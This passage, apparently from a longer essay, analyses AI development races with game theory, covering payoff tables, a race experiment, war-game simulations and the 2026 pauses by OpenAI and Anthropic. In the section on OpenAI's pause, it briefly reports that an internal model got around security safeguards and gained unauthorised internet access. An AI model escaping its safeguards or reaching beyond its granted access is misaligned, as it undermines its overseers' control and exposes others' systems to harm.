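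Climate treaties involve many countries and gradual emissions, so they are only loosely comparable to a race between two AI developers. But a similar problem could arise if one developer thinks safety research has caught up and the other thinks it lags far behind. The first would believe it was advancing no faster than safety research allowed, while the second would think the first had started racing and would race too. If both were playing grim trigger, neither would cooperate again, so an honest disagreement would lead to a permanent race.

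A red line like the one Conitzer suggests would reduce this danger if both developers could measure it, for example as a score on a set of tests or a limit on computing power. It does not have to match the true threshold exactly. If it is too low, the developers give up some safe progress, and each has a stronger reason to cross it. Both can keep the agreement and still have a disaster if the line is too high.

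## What experiments and the events of 2026 show

Researchers running an experiment set the payoffs, so they can see how people behave in a known game. Outsiders watching AI developers have to infer the payoffs from what the developers do, which can at best rule out some of the games they might be playing.

### A race among imitators

The main experiment on AI races builds on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which developers race for supremacy in some field of AI. Each developer works either safely, at a speed of 1, or unsafely, at a higher speed s. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers who finish together split it. A developer who always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

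The players in this model copy whoever is doing better, with occasional errors, rather than calculating their best move. Han and colleagues work out which behaviour spreads. In a short race, where the final prize outweighs everything earned along the way, mutual safety is better for everyone if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but safe work spreads only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). At a speed of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone and conclude that regulation is needed there. They argue that regulation below this range would do harm by slowing down work that is worth the risk.

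The dilemma zone contains two different games. If both players get 1 per round when they work safely, the short-race payoffs are T = 2s(1 − p), R = 1, P = s(1 − p) and S = 0. With s at 1.5, that gives:

| Chance of a setback | Game | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe work |
| 67% to 78% | Stag hunt | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Stag hunt | Safe work |

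In the third row, mutual safety is an equilibrium, but unsafe work is risk-dominant, and imitators drift towards it. Assurance might be enough to keep developers working safely there, but in the second row they would need a penalty.

In a long race, what developers earn each round matters more than the distant prize, so safe work spreads even at a 60 per cent risk, a risk at which it would die out in a short race. Developers in a long race can also be too cautious when the risk is low enough that all of them would gain from going faster.

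### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a similar race with human participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe, which moved it forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average.

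The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The loser did not face this risk.

In a single round, T, P, R and S were 2.4, 2, 1 and 0.6, which is a deadlock. The whole race is another matter. Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 points before allowing for a setback, so mutual safety is better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent. If each player had to choose one course for the entire race, the payoffs would be:

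| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt | 56% |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the maximum risk is between 13 and 51.5 per cent, so none of the three groups played one.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no difference. Participants' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. Participants did choose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent group, by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group after seeing their first results, and South Africans made up 69 per cent of it, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per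 cent group. With controls for nationality and other traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The lack of a difference between 60 and 90 per cent is surprising. In the table, the required trust falls from 68 per cent to 3 per cent between those two rows, so players in the 90 per cent group should have played safe even if they had little hope that the rival would. They probably didn't because they could cheat a little. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent, the race lasts nine rounds, and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A small breach is therefore worthwhile even though racing flat out is not. A pause that lets both sides build carefully would have the same weakness.

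A rival can copy the other player's last move. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that at 90 per cent the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, so both keep playing Safe. At 10 and 60 per cent, both play Unsafe throughout. Real players showed no such jump from Unsafe to Safe. The researchers' evolutionary model fits the data best when players hardly imitate success, which suggests that much of the behaviour was noise.

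### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The clearest pattern in the data is that players followed their rivals. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. Some of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two risk-takers paired by chance will seem to copy each other. The regression planned in advance allows for such differences. Its estimate of the effect is less than half as large as in the comparable later analysis and narrowly misses statistical significance.

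The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The results are hard to interpret partly because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so a lead is also a sign that a player likes to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

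Still, the finding is consistent with the theory that laggards have more reason to gamble. The copying fits a stag hunt, but it also fits a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where copying is a common strategy.

The experiment is a poor guide to loss of control because a setback hurt only the winner, so a player could avoid it by coming second. In a race to self-improving AI, loss of control would hurt the runner-up too. In the experiment, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent and a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who started with Safe and then copied the rival would stay half a step behind and expect 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for choosing Unsafe from the start.

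### Stag hunts in the laboratory

In a stag hunt, the equilibrium that both players prefer may require the riskier move. Economists have tested what people do in such cases, most famously in experiments by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil, whose participants played coordination games repeatedly without talking to each other. Crawford (1991) notes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that the participants consistently favoured some equilibria over others. The standard rules theorists use to choose among equilibria did not explain the pattern. Uncertainty about what the other players would do seemed to drive it.

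Economists at first took these experiments as evidence that coordination failure is common, but others have since argued that it is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The findings more consistently show that people respond strongly to how risky each move is. That supports measures that reduce what a developer loses by holding back while a rival races. Tests of Aumann's objection to promises have been inconclusive, so we don't know how much a declaration of restraint would help. Unlike laboratory players, who know their payoffs, AI developers disagree about theirs.

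### What happened to agreements in a war game

The simulation game Intelligence Rising is closer to the real situation but offers less experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. All four teams choose their actions at the same time and can keep them secret.

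Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with large AI research resources defected. Cheating was easier when the parties had put little effort into verification. In a typical case, a team signed a treaty against advancing the frontier before safety research was complete, then kept advancing it in secret. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it in their laboratories.

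This is less bad for cooperation than it sounds. If each of four parties independently had an 80 per cent chance of complying, at least one would defect in 59 per cent of games. A secret defection also doesn't show why the team defected. A team that cheated even though it trusted the others was behaving as in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken, while one that cheated because it expected others to cheat could have been in a stag hunt.

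Negotiations held under pressure in the last stage usually failed to satisfy both states. The best outcomes came from building trust over years and then signing treaties with strong verification. Even so, the facilitators usually rolled dice to decide whether the finished AI was safe.

These lessons come from three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They designed the companies in it to race ahead unless governments act, so some of the racing came from the rules. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were also unusual, with at least some AI expertise in 39 games, and people who worry about AI may cooperate more readily than real officials would. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement might fail than for estimating how often one would.

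### What conduct can reveal

Outside the laboratory, a developer's choices say something about its payoffs, at least as it sees them. In a game played once, the inferences are:

| What the developer does | What it suggests | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely asks for a joint pause | R above P | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, chicken, harmony | Deadlock |
| Races while rivals race | P above S | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock | Chicken, harmony |
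| Holds while rivals race | S above P | Chicken, harmony | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, deadlock |
| Keeps a pause that rivals keep | R above T | Stag hunt, harmony | Prisoner's dilemma, chicken, deadlock |

Only the last row distinguishes a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, and it applies only when rivals are already pausing. Even then, a developer in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may keep pausing because it fears how rivals would respond if it resumed. The third row supports its conclusion only if the developer gives something up by holding back and gets no separate benefit from it, such as avoiding a lawsuit, protecting secrets or winning good publicity.

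### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He wanted to give risk prevention time to keep up, partly because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. He also warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

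Taken at face value, the essay is evidence against deadlock, since Amodei would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would stick to a slowdown if it could gain by defecting, so it fits a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt equally well.

Amodei argues against a complete halt. He wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply leave the technology to authoritarian powers. The first objection is that R, the payoff when everyone holds back, is low. The second assumes that someone else will build anyway, so it concerns S, the payoff for holding back alone. Even if both objections are true, a joint slowdown can still be worth having.

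His proposals also combine remedies for different games. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the September essay proposed three steps:

- Companies would accept evaluators embedded inside them.
- Democratic governments and the industry would regulate the pace of AI together.
- The United States would coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

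Embedded evaluators would suit the race if it is a stag hunt, and regulation would suit it if it is a prisoner's dilemma. Export controls are meant to keep China behind. A larger lead may make it easier for American developers to hold back, but the theory of unequal rivals suggests it also gives the rival that is behind more reason to gamble.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published one too. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before each new threshold. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also asked for common industry standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. A company in a harmony game would need such protection less, so the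 request fits a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or chicken.

OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and have humans lose control of the future, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). This compares having no superintelligence with a certain loss of control, but developers face a gamble in which they may keep control and gain the benefits of superintelligence. Someone who agreed with OpenAI's statement could therefore still accept a 10 per cent risk of losing control.

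### OpenAI's pause

In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models so it could work on safety and security. Business Standard reports that the pause followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position, which implies that at least some rivals did not pause.

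If so, OpenAI paused while others raced, which means racing was not its dominant move at that moment, and the pause fits chicken or harmony better than a prisoner's dilemma. But OpenAI may have stopped mainly to protect itself, since an AI that breaks into other people's systems can bring its owner lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. In that case, the pause is weak evidence of how OpenAI weighs a catastrophe that would harm everyone.

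The reason for a pause also affects how long it can last. A company that stops to repair a fault will prefer to hold only until it has made the repair. It may then be back in the same game as before, unless the incident has also raised its estimate of the danger from the next model.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic says no incident prompted its pause, which makes the pause more informative. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities. Anthropic had planned to begin in November, so the delay was at least six weeks.

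Amodei called the six-week pause very substantial in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The delay sets Anthropic back most relative to its American rivals, which American law could also restrain.

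A delay this short is much less than fully holding, since Anthropic expects to resume racing within weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that the company continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up for some of the lost time. So the delay is evidence that full speed was not Anthropic's best move in November, but it doesn't show that the company would yield to a rival who was about to win.

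Some of the work also helps Anthropic to compete. Amodei gave two main purposes for the delay, better alignment and better security for the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights catches up with the company that trained the model, so a company in a prisoner's dilemma might spend six weeks on security just to protect its chance of winning. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. It has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others are to follow, including some who led work on capabilities. Competition is a weaker explanation for these moves, because part of that effort will slow the next model without making it harder to steal.

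Publicity is another possible motive. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, and the essay was Amodei's first major piece since the listing. Investors might reward the company for looking responsible or punish it for delaying its next product. We can't infer from the timing alone which reaction Anthropic expected.

### Fourteen days alone, ninety by law

The measure most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. After Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei describes this as a first step towards slowing self-improvement. He proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend. Safety research would be exempt.

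The gap between these figures may be the best clue to Anthropic's payoffs. If the company were in a harmony game over the whole period, it would wait 60 days now, whatever its rivals did. If racing were dominant from the first day, it wouldn't wait at all. Its choice makes sense if the first two weeks of testing are worth the lost time even when rivals keep going, but the next two months are worth it only if rivals wait too. If so, Anthropic is in a harmony game over a short delay and in a prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt over a long one.

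The comparison is loose. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary measures experiments, so the 14 days may be a trial. His proposed law would apply to models that are much more capable than their predecessors, which may be a narrower group. People who want a law also often ask for more than they expect to get. But the general point doesn't depend on Anthropic. Restraint is a matter of degree, and a developer may willingly take the first steps alone but need a guarantee before going further.

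Amodei evidently thinks the state has to provide such guarantees. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His proposed law would let regulators block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and assurance among the willing developers would not solve it.

### Racing to the top

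Anthropic explains its decision to compete as part of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful development can succeed commercially and rivals copy it to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, restraint earns a reward that raises the payoff for holding back, whatever the rival does. A large enough reward would turn even a prisoner's dilemma into harmony.

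The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that its rivals copy this too. He considers the standard at Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so in his view getting rivals to adopt it does not make up for encouraging them to race. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. If so, the race to the top is no reason to stay in front, and Anthropic could slow down further without losing its influence.

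Amodei has another reason to want a careful developer in the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their models, and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. That is a good argument for a joint slowdown, because it means more time makes everyone safer. But a developer that believes it and also thinks itself more careful than its rivals has a reason to win the race, which is Tan's "saviour premium" again.

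Anthropic's next decision will be a better test than its essays. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if its security and alignment aren't good enough by January. If it did so while its rivals were training larger models, its losses would grow every week, and publicity or the protection of trade secrets would become a less plausible reason for the delay.
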